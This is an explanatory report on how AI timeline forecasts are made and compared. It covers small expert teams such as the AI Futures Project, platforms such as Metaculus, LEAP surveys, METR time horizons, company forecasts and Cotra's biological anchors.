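# Forecasting AI Timelines: Small Expert Teams and Forecasting Platforms Compared

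## What an AI timeline forecast is and who makes one

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated capability, such as writing software without human engineers or doing every kind of office work. Careful forecasters give a probability distribution over dates, for example some chance that the capability arrives by 2028, a larger chance by 2035, and a remaining chance that it arrives much later or never. Governments, companies and philanthropies use these forecasts to decide how urgently to write rules, hire people or spend money.

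Most timeline forecasts come either from small teams of specialists who study AI progress closely and publish under their own names, or from websites, markets and survey organisations that combine probabilities from large groups of people.

An AI "timeline" can mean the time until any of several events. In the newsletter thezvi, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz listed, among others, the creation of an AI system with a particular ability, AI changing the physical world, and the point after which human decisions can no longer alter the outcome. These events could happen years apart. Public forecasts are mostly about when a capability will first appear. Newspapers mostly call that capability artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

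### Reading a distribution

A forecaster's median is the year by which she thinks the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived. Her 10th percentile is the year by which she gives it a 10% chance, and her 90th percentile the year by which she gives it 90%. Here are two invented forecasters with the same median:

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 2032 | 2035 | 2040 |
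| Forecaster B | 2028 | 2035 | 2080 |

A headline would report both forecasts as "AGI by 2035". Suppose a ministry needs three years to set up an inspectorate and will accept at most a one-in-ten risk that AGI comes first. Its deadline then depends on when the forecast probability of AGI reaches 10%, not on the median. If the ministry trusts Forecaster A, the inspectorate has to be ready in 2032 and work can start in 2029. If it trusts Forecaster B, the deadline is 2028 and work should have started in 2025.

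Real timeline distributions tend to look like B's, with a long tail of late dates. The AI Futures Project, a small research group that forecasts AI progress, gave one reason on its blog. It expects growth in computing power and the research workforce to slow over time, so if the milestone does not come soon, the remaining probability is spread over many years.

In a lopsided distribution like this, the most likely single year, the mode, usually comes before the median. The group's best-known work, the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, is an example. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's contributors, explained that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "intelligence explosion", a runaway speed-up in which AI improves AI, had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. The story kept its date because Kokotajlo still thought 2027 was the most likely single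 year. Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, so 2027 was not the team's median. The post suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

Some medians also depend on a condition that is easy to overlook. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100, as judged by a majority vote of the survey's participants. If AGI does arrive before 2100, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. For one person with these views, the overall chance is 40% by 2050 (80% of 50%) and 60% by 2065. That person's unconditional median therefore falls between those years, later than the 2050 a headline would give.

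Published percentiles also depend partly on how the question was asked. A survey can ask for the year by which a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving, or for the chance that it arrives by a given year. The older expert survey that Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded used both forms for 32 milestones. Someone with a settled distribution would give matching answers, but most people don't have one. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) points to a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the two forms produced very different results.

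### Capability forecasts, benchmarks and the time horizon

A timeline forecast estimates when AI will reach a particular achievement. A capability forecast instead estimates what AI will have achieved by a particular date, for example the best score that any AI will have on a certain test at the end of 2026. The test is usually a benchmark, which is a set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI models. Benchmarks were for years the main way to track progress, and The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* likens them to standardised exams.

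Benchmarks suit forecasters because they give numerical results soon, but they are less objective than they look because a score can depend on the software used to run the model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model scored 99.9% with special software and 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software. A forecast of 80% would have been too low or too high depending on which run counted.

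The time horizon has become the dominant measure in discussions of AI timelines. It comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a large set of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, with lower chances for longer tasks. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Its 80% time horizon, which is always shorter, is the length at which the curve crosses 80%.

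METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes and that the best models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by November 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

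A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. The AI has about an even chance of success across such tasks overall, but its chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of a competent newcomer to the project, and an employee who knows the code would often be quicker.

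Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This is a problem for forecasts that extend the line on the chart to get a date.

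The larger doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble real work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update to the measurements, added some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If those tasks were like METR's, a model with a one-week horizon on METR's tasks should complete far more of them.

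In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same experts for both capability and timeline forecasts. The median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours before the survey closed. For the timeline forecasts, the median expert gave 2030 for an 80% horizon of eight hours and 2050 for AGI. The experts evidently thought that time horizons don't measure most of the progress needed to reach AGI, so whether they are right about the benchmark only partly shows whether they are right about the date of AGI.

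### A few specialists or many forecasters

A small expert team can choose its question and spend months on it. The AI Futures Project, for example, forecasts a milestone it defined itself, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is the point at which an AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Such a team can also revise its forecast quickly and explain why. On 5 November 2026, METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. According to thezvi, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project then moved his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027, and the group published a long analysis of its reasons.

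*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* defends this way of working because experts disagree and mostly have not thought deeply about forecasting AGI. On that view, polling them is a poor substitute for working through the problem. But a few people who read the same reports and know each other can all make the same mistake. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the most alarmed forecasters as a small world where two of the prominent voices are married to each other, and notes that many of their premises remain hotly contested. Even Mowshowitz, who agreed that dates should move earlier, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%.

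A forecasting platform starts with a fixed question. Metaculus is the largest platform for AI questions. Anyone may join, as The Decoder explains, and the site combines members' predictions into one forecast and scores each member's accuracy, which gives people a reason to return and update. In February 2026, according to a copy of the Metaculus page on Longterm Wiki, about 1,800 people had forecast when someone would announce the first general AI system, and their combined estimate was April 2033. Most of them probably spent far less time on the question than a specialist would, but the hope is that their errors differ and partly cancel out.

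A prediction market uses real or play money for the same purpose. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays, say, one dollar if an event happens by a certain date. If the contract trades at 30 cents, one can read the price as a probability of about 30%.

An expert panel asks everyone the same questions, as a platform does, but only invited people may answer. The survey with the 2050 median belongs to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project of the Forecasting Research Institute. LEAP surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Because the same people return, the institute can tell whether results changed because people revised their opinions or because the panel's membership changed. Among 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026,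 the expected impact of AI by 2040 rose by 0.20 points for the experts and 0.39 for the superforecasters on a ten-point scale of technological importance.

Hired groups of superforecasters fall between small expert teams and forecasting platforms. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US government, recruits people on their records and sells their combined probabilities to clients. Samotsvety is a much smaller group of forecasters with strong records. It is the size of a specialist team, but its credibility rests on past scores, mostly from other subjects. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out two weaknesses: Samotsvety's members have a special interest in AI, and skill at forecasting the near future may not carry over to radically new events decades away. These groups also overlap with expert teams. Lifland, a leader of Samotsvety,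 also worked on the *AI 2027* forecasts.

### Judgement and models, inside and outside views

Forecasters also use different methods. Some rely on direct judgement, weighing everything they know and then naming a probability or a date. Others make model-based forecasts, in which they write down inputs and a rule and calculate the date from them.

As a toy model, suppose that AI could replace a software engineer once its time horizon reaches a working year, about 2,000 hours. Starting from a horizon of one 40-hour working week, that is a fiftyfold increase, or about 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would get there in about 20 months, in mid-2028. At the older pace of seven months, it would take more than three years, until early 2030. These dates depend on judgments about which pace will hold and whether a working year is the right threshold. Another person might set the threshold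 at ten years, or say that no horizon on tidy, self-contained tasks would be enough. The advantage of the model is that a critic can find these choices and change them. Many forecasters adjust a model's output to allow for what the model leaves out, which gives an all-things-considered forecast.

Forecasters also differ in the kind of evidence they use. Those who take the inside view look at how AI companies do research, which steps AI can already take over, and what would still slow the work down. Those who take the outside view look instead at similar cases in the past, such as how long earlier exponential trends lasted or how much earlier inventions changed society. Moore's law, the steady doubling in the density of components on computer chips, held for more than 50 years, according to The Indian Express. LEAP's ten-point scale allows a comparison with earlier inventions. In spring 2026,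 its experts gave on average a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be on the level of electricity, and a 24% chance that it would be on the level of agriculture. The outside view depends on which past cases a forecaster chooses, but it provides no way to decide which are the best match. Chips suggest steady and rapid improvement, while electricity took decades to spread through factories and homes.

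Both small teams and crowds can build models on the inside view or judge from the outside. A specialist team may lean on historical growth rates, and a Metaculus member may extend a trend in a spreadsheet or adopt a small team's model whole. A company executive who names a year in an interview is using direct judgement, however much he knows about the mechanism. Knowing that one forecast came from a team and another from a platform therefore does not explain why they disagree.

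### Dates two decades apart

Forecasts made in 2026 differed very widely. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September that people would probably look back and date the creation of AGI to about that time. In November, the AI Futures Project's members gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 if nobody deliberately slowed development. The Metaculus estimate in February was 2033, and the LEAP experts' median in spring was 2050.

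The four sources forecast different events, and only the AI Futures Project gave its answer after METR's report on Anthropic, so some of this gap does not reflect disagreement. Newspapers can still print every one of these dates as the year of "AGI", and readers who have to act on one will plan very differently depending on which they see. A regulator who expects the event in 2027 has to manage with existing staff and legal powers, while one who expects it in 2050 has time to train new inspectors.

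## Deciding exactly which event to forecast

Rewording a question can move a forecast by decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task, and 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job, yet the two dates were 69 years apart.

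Forecasts of "AGI" differ for the same reason. The AI Futures Project has mostly stopped using the term and uses narrower milestones instead. The table compares three of these milestones with events whose timing other forecasters have tried to predict. One of those other events comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters.

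| Event | What AI must do | What settles the matter | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AI Futures Project) | Write an AI company's software alone, as productively as its human coders would without AI | A choice the company would make if it had to | Mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo's median, April 2026) |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (AI Futures Project) | Do AI research alone, as well as a staff of the best human researchers would without AI | A choice the company would make if it had to | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
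| Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI (AI Futures Project) | Match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No set procedure | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AGI (LEAP) | Beat 90th-percentile professionals at 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost | Agreement by most of LEAP's panellists | Experts: 80% before 2100, with a median of 2050 if it happens |
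| AGI (XPT) | Whatever the philosopher Nick Bostrom would call AGI | Bostrom's word | By 2050: superforecasters 20.5%, experts 45.5% (2022) |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | Pass a simple Turing test, a language test and a school maths exam, and master an Atari game | Public announcement of a system that qualifies | September 2027 |
| First general AI (Metaculus) | Pass a hard Turing test, build a model car, and score 90% on a knowledge test and a coding test | A demonstration, a credible claim by the developer or a committee vote | November 2030 |

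### Milestones inside an AI company

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the Automated Coder as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The choice is between using only AI and using only human engineers. A company at that point might still do best with both and keep every engineer, so the milestone does not imply the end of programming jobs.

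The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone extends the comparison to research, which also requires choosing experiments and interpreting their results, a skill the AI Futures Project calls research taste. The AI's taste must match that of a research staff in which everyone is as good as the company's best researcher. The AI must also qualify as an Automated Coder, so this milestone cannot come first. An AI can use at most 5% of the company's computing power to meet the coding standard and at most 1% to meet the research standard.

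TED-AI covers all cognitive work, not just work at AI companies. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that "virtually all cognitive tasks" means nothing until someone puts a number on "virtually", since the last 1% may be far harder than the 1% before it. The group's technical notes set the threshold at 95% of remote jobs in the United States, which TED-AI could automate given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It only has to be able to do any tenth of those jobs at once, using half of the country's AI computing power.

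The group has also changed milestones over time. Its 2025 forecasts were mainly about a "superhuman coder", an AI as productive as a company with 30 times as many coders, each as good as its best one and 30 times faster. The Automated Coder is easier to reach, so a difference between the group's 2025 and 2026 dates for coding may partly reflect the new milestone rather than a change of mind about AI.

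### Events that people judge

LEAP's definition of AGI sets a lower standard of quality than TED-AI, since its benchmark is a 90th-percentile professional rather than the best in the field, but it is stricter in other ways. The system must be commercially available, so a model that a company keeps for its own researchers does not count. Running it may cost at most five times as much as human labour. It must also succeed in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single profession that is hard to automate could delay the date by years.

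Panellists forecast the year in which more than half of LEAP's panel would agree that such a system exists, and experts might take a while to agree. LEAP is a three-year project, so somebody would have to reassemble the panel to hold a vote in 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute also described the event inconsistently. A footnote to its summary describes AI that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

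These differences make LEAP's date later than TED-AI's, but probably not by 20 years. Somebody who expected TED-AI in 2027 would hardly expect to wait until 2050 for its release, lower running costs and the panel's agreement. Most of that gap must be real disagreement about how fast AI will improve, though some of it may be because LEAP's experts answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic.

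In the XPT, definitions mattered more. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the tournament's median superforecaster gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In a follow-up survey that defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or a transformation of similar size, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI even by 2070. They gave a 3.8% chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, which the survey defined as a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by more than 15%. The experts' answers fell in the same order, from 45.5% to 25% to 16%.

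The follow-up survey had 78 superforecasters, compared with about 30 for the Bostrom question, and offered no rewards for accuracy. It ran from November 2022 to February 2023, so many people probably answered after the release of ChatGPT, which should have raised their estimates if it had any effect. The most likely reason for the drop is that participants thought Bostrom would call something AGI well before AI could replace human workers.

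### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus relies mainly on tests. Its easier question is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, which a member named Anthony posted in January 2020. A single system has to do four things:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges chat with it and try to tell it from a person, at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize, an old competition for chatbots
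- solve Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, after seeing fewer than ten SAT papers in training
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms

Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (February 2026) relayed a post in which Ethan Mollick, a business professor, counted three of the four as done, with only the Atari game left. But the three successes came from three different models, GPT-4.5, GPT-3 and GPT-4, and the question requires a single system to do all four. AI companies also rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't easily check how many SAT papers a model has seen.

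The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), replaces these tests with tougher ones. The Turing test lasts two hours and includes images and audio, and the judges are told to try to expose the machine. The system must be able to direct a robot to assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent. It must also average 90% on a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects and solve 90% of interview-style coding problems on the first attempt.

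Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a play-money prediction market, gives the full rules for settling it. A direct demonstration counts, as does a "confident credible statement" by the developer that its system could pass. If there is neither, a committee of the question's author and two AI experts of his choice can decide by majority vote. This copy requires the system to score at least 75% in every academic subject and to average 90%. By February 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, only the 90% average remained. Members who forecast under the older wording and never returned had therefore predicted a slightly harder event.

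Since a system must pass all four tests, the date depends on the last one it passes. Ånestrand (2025), in *Forecasting AGI*, judged that AI was furthest from passing the robotics and coding tests, and that robotics was improving more slowly of the two. In October 2025, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) had a median of May 2029, four years before the median for all four tests. Fewer people had answered the Turing test question, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the date for "general AI" partly reflects expectations about robotics. Neither TED-AI nor LEAP's AGI requires physical work, a difference that charts of AGI forecasts often ignore. In *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), FutureSearch plots Metaculus alongside individual researchers under one definition, the automation of most purely cognitive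 labour, though it acknowledges that this definition fits some of the researchers' forecasts only loosely.

The medians on both questions have moved a lot. Hadshar gives the October 2022 medians, Longterm Wiki preserved two from early 2026, and the rest come from Metaculus.

| When | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Around the start of 2025 | December 2026 | April 2030 |
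| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| About June 2026 | June 2028 | – |
| Between July and October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The largest move came earlier in the decade, when the median for weakly general AI dropped from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year, according to The Decoder. The median then drifted later, and from the end of 2024 to mid-2026, when Metaculus showed June 2028, it stayed almost exactly two years away. AI improved enormously over those 18 months, so slow progress is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps nobody had publicly shown one system passing all four tests, including the video game, and forecasters kept moving the date later as time passed. If so, the median depended partly on whether forecasters expected anyone to run the tests.

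The ranges around the latest medians are also wide. For the first general AI, the middle half of the distribution on Metaculus runs from March 2028 to October 2036.

### Removing the condition from a median

LEAP's median of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The unconditional median is the year in which the conditional chance, multiplied by the experts' 80% chance of AGI before 2100, reaches 50%:

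0.8 × (conditional chance) = 0.5, so the conditional chance = 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625

The unconditional median is therefore the 62.5th percentile of the conditional distribution, halfway between the 50th (2050) and the 75th (2065). If the probability is spread evenly over those years, that is 2057 or 2058. The same method puts a 25% overall chance at about 2042, compared with 2039 in the conditional forecast. Superforecasters also gave the condition an 80% chance, and their conditional median was 2047, so their unconditional median is later than that.

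The calculation is exact for one person, apart from the interpolation. LEAP's figures are medians across many people, and the expert with the middle answer to one question may not have the middle answer to the next. Here are three invented panellists:

| | Chance before 2100 | Median if it happens | 75th percentile if it happens | Unconditional median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 99% | 2040 | 2050 | 2040 |
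| Ben | 80% | 2070 | 2080 | 2075 |
| Chloe | 50% | 2050 | 2065 | 2100 |
| Middle answer | 80% | 2050 | 2065 | 2075 |

The first three medians match LEAP's, so the formula would give 2057 or 2058. But the median of the panellists' own unconditional medians is 2075. With other panellists, the formula could give a date that is too late instead. The shortcut works if the people who think AGI is more likely also expect it sooner, because then the same person tends to give the median answer to each question. That is plausible for LEAP, so the late 2050s are a reasonable estimate, but only the individual answers could confirm it.

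### Assuming that nobody slows down

The AI Futures Project places a different kind of condition on its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Three months earlier, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had adopted a similar rule, forecasting what happens if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. That update acknowledged that earlier forecasts had been unclear on this, because the group's supplementary notes implied that its dates allowed for government action and other non-technical delays, while some forecasters had assumed no such delays.

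Metaculus's questions don't assume that nobody slows development. Its members have to allow for anything that could delay AI, and on the harder question they have listed factors including strong American regulation and a war over Taiwan. To compare the two sources, a reader has to add her own estimate of the chance of a slowdown. Suppose she accepts a 60% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody slows development, and sees a 25% chance of a slowdown that would rule it out. Her overall chance is 0.75 × 60%, or 45%.

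A condition like this can help a government decide whether to slow AI down, because the government needs to know what would happen if it did nothing. A forecast that already allows for government action would make that less clear. But the condition also makes the forecast harder to check. Lifland and colleagues argue for an industry-wide pause, so they hope their own condition fails. If it does, nobody will learn whether the forecast was right, and if companies slow down only a little, people will argue about whether the slowdown was "substantial".

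### Easy to check or worth knowing

A platform has to settle its questions in a way that strangers will accept, even when they lose points or money. This favours tests with scores, but an AI can pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to show. Ånestrand warns that a system could pass all of Metaculus's tests for general AI and still be unable to work independently enough to replace human workers. Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the system that settles Metaculus's question would not really be AGI. That market was tiny, and its outcome depends on whether its creator feels comfortable calling the system AGI, which is the sort of judgement Metaculus's tests were meant to avoid.

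The tests can also be too hard. An AI that did every office job would still fail if it could not build the model car. A regulator who cared about office jobs could therefore get either a false alarm or no alarm from Metaculus's question.

Small teams can forecast the event that matters to them, but they may never be able to show that it has happened. No AI company will dismiss its engineers just to test whether it has an Automated Coder. In 2028, the AI Futures Project and its critics could sincerely disagree about whether the Superhuman AI Researcher had arrived.

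Companies' own forecasts can be vaguer still. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI", with intellectual abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. An AI might match Nobel Prize winners at proving theorems long before it could run a laboratory. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to work out what the forecast would mean in practice before arguing against it.

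Human judges, such as LEAP's panel or Bostrom, can recognise when an AI passes a narrow test only on a technicality. But using judges means forecasters have to predict their opinions as well as the technology. Judges may also become harder to impress as AI improves, and they may not be available when the question is resolved. Bostrom was born in 1973, so a question about his opinion in 2100 needs a rule for who would replace him.

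It is often better to ask two questions, one about the event that matters and one about a sign of it that anybody can check. LEAP did this by asking about both AGI and METR's time horizon. Forecasters should also say how likely the sign is to appear without the event. Without that probability, a reader who sees an AI reach an eight-hour time horizon in 2028 won't know how far to revise her date for AGI.

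### A checklist for writing or reading a question

- **Ability:** What must the AI do, and must it beat an average worker, a good professional or the best in the world? Does one failed task or occupation rule it out?
- **Physical work:** Does the AI need to control a robot?
- **Cost and access:** How much may the AI cost to run, and does a system count if its developer keeps it private?
- **Date:** Is the forecast for when the ability exists, when somebody announces it or when other people agree that it exists?
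- **Judge:** Who decides, on what evidence, and who takes over if that person or panel is gone?
- **Conditions:** Does the forecast assume that the event will happen at all, or that nobody will slow AI down? What is the date without those assumptions?
- **Mismatch:** Could an AI pass without having the ability that matters, or have the ability and never pass?
- **Changes:** Is the wording the same as when the earlier forecasts were made?

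## What small teams at AI companies, philanthropies and research organisations forecast

AI companies forecast how good their next models will be and how soon AI will speed up its own development. Philanthropies use forecasts to choose grants. Independent research organisations forecast mostly for other people's use. They include METR, the AI Futures Project and Epoch AI, which collects data on computing power and benchmark scores. The table lists some of the best-known forecasts from all three groups.

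| Forecaster | Forecast | Main evidence | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4's loss, a measure of its errors (2023) | Much smaller training runs | Planning a costly training run |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Unpublished | Company goal |
| Anthropic | AI progress at twice its normal pace (November 2026) | Mostly unpublished | Safety rules |
| Ajeya Cotra, Open Philanthropy | Transformative AI, with a median of about 2050 (2020) and then about 2040 (2022) | Computation in brains and evolution, price trends | Grants |
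| Tom Davidson, Open Philanthropy | About three years from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them (2023) | An economic model | Grants |
| Epoch AI | Training runs 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's feasible by 2030 (2024) | Supplies of power, chips and data | Public information |
| METR | A one-month time horizon between late 2028 and early 2031 (2025) | Tasks timed on people | Judging risk |
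| AI Futures Project | A Superhuman AI Researcher, likely in 2027 (November 2026) | METR's report on Anthropic, several extrapolations | The case for a pause |

### Predicting the next model

A company about to spend a fortune on training a model wants to know beforehand what it will get. OpenAI described one way to find out in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Its developers trained a series of small models with GPT-4's methods, none using more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. They measured each model's loss, a number for how badly it predicts the next piece of text, and fitted a curve:

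L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the computing power used in training, L is the loss, and c is the level below which the loss cannot fall, however much computing power is added. The exponent b is negative, so the loss falls as C grows. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss by extending the curve shortly after training began.

Nobody can tell from a low loss what a model can do, so OpenAI also predicted how many exercises GPT-4 would solve on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. It left out the 15 hardest exercises and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions worked well for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. Meta used a similar method in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It predicted the model's loss on the correct answers to a benchmark's questions and converted that loss into a score, which was slightly lower than the finished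 model's actual score.

These methods predict what a known training recipe will produce with more computing power. They give a date only if the company also knows when it will train the model, and they can fail if developers change the recipe. Companies still make such predictions but now publish much less about them. In 2026, METR's staff saw Anthropic's forecasts for its future models, but *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from passing them on.

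The dates that companies publish are often targets, with no probability attached. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set goals of an intern-level automated research assistant by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and warned that the company might not meet them. A year later OpenAI said it was making strong progress towards the second goal, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Managers may choose a date they have only a one-in-three chance of meeting because it makes people work faster, and an ambitious date also attracts staff and investors. Altman's goals do show that people with access to OpenAI's unreleased models thought 2028 was worth aiming for.

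### How Anthropic met a threshold by expecting to

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets the company's rules for handling dangerous AI capabilities. One of its thresholds concerns AI that automates AI research. According to Zinner, this threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have brought at the baseline.

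For the second test, Anthropic compares the current pace of progress with both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it ever sustained without such help. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so a doubling that came only from hiring more people or buying more chips wouldn't count. Continuing the trend must also seem likely to speed progress up further. A doubling of researchers' productivity would not qualify by itself, because research also needs computing power for experiments.

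Anthropic can meet this test by either observing the doubling or expecting it. Expectations count because benchmark scores lag behind research. By the time a run of scores shows faster progress, the research behind those models is over, so safeguards triggered only by the scores may come too late to cover it.

Anthropic's public position changed quickly in 2026. Its August risk report said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said that the overall speed-up could plausibly have passed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks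 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the threshold already, although Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not yet".

On 26 October Anthropic filed its prospectus for selling shares to the public, which warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it amended the prospectus to admit that this had already happened, and said it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 9 November it released Claude Mythos 5.2 and said that this model did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. On 10 November it amended the prospectus again to say it had concluded that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models,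 not on what it had observed from current ones.

The last two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. But because Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, no later event could prove the forecast wrong. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom, so investors reading an amended legal document were among the first to learn of the forecast.

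The practical consequences are mostly closer monitoring. Anthropic plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, do more security research and publish risk reports for outside review. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it can't commit to following them alone. Anthropic would therefore lose only some money and effort in a false alarm, which is a good reason to let an uncertain forecast trigger the rule. If the rule had required the company to stop training models, managers would have had a much stronger motive to forecast less progress.

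### Forecasts for giving money away

Open Philanthropy, a large American foundation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, was funding work on AI risk years before ChatGPT. To decide how much to spend, its leaders wanted to know when to expect "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's.

In a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI from the amount that went into producing human intelligence. A brain performing about 10^15 operations per second performs about 10^24 in 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, and this was the starting point for her lowest anchor. Her highest, about 10^41 operations, was the computation performed by the nervous systems of all our ancestors over the course of evolution. She gave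 most weight to estimates in between, which were based on the computation needed to train a neural network roughly as powerful as a brain.

Cotra then estimated when somebody could afford that much computation. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the amount required every two to three years, that its price would halve about every two and a half years, and that the largest training budgets would grow until they reached about 1% of a large country's economic output. If both halvings take two and a half years, the cost of a given result falls fourfold in that time. Once budgets stop growing, a tenfold larger requirement then delays the date by about four years:

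2.5 × log(10) ÷ log(4) ≈ 4.2 years

The lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of 10^17, which shifts the forecast by roughly 70 years, so the result depends largely on the choice of weights. Cotra's weights gave a median of about 2050.

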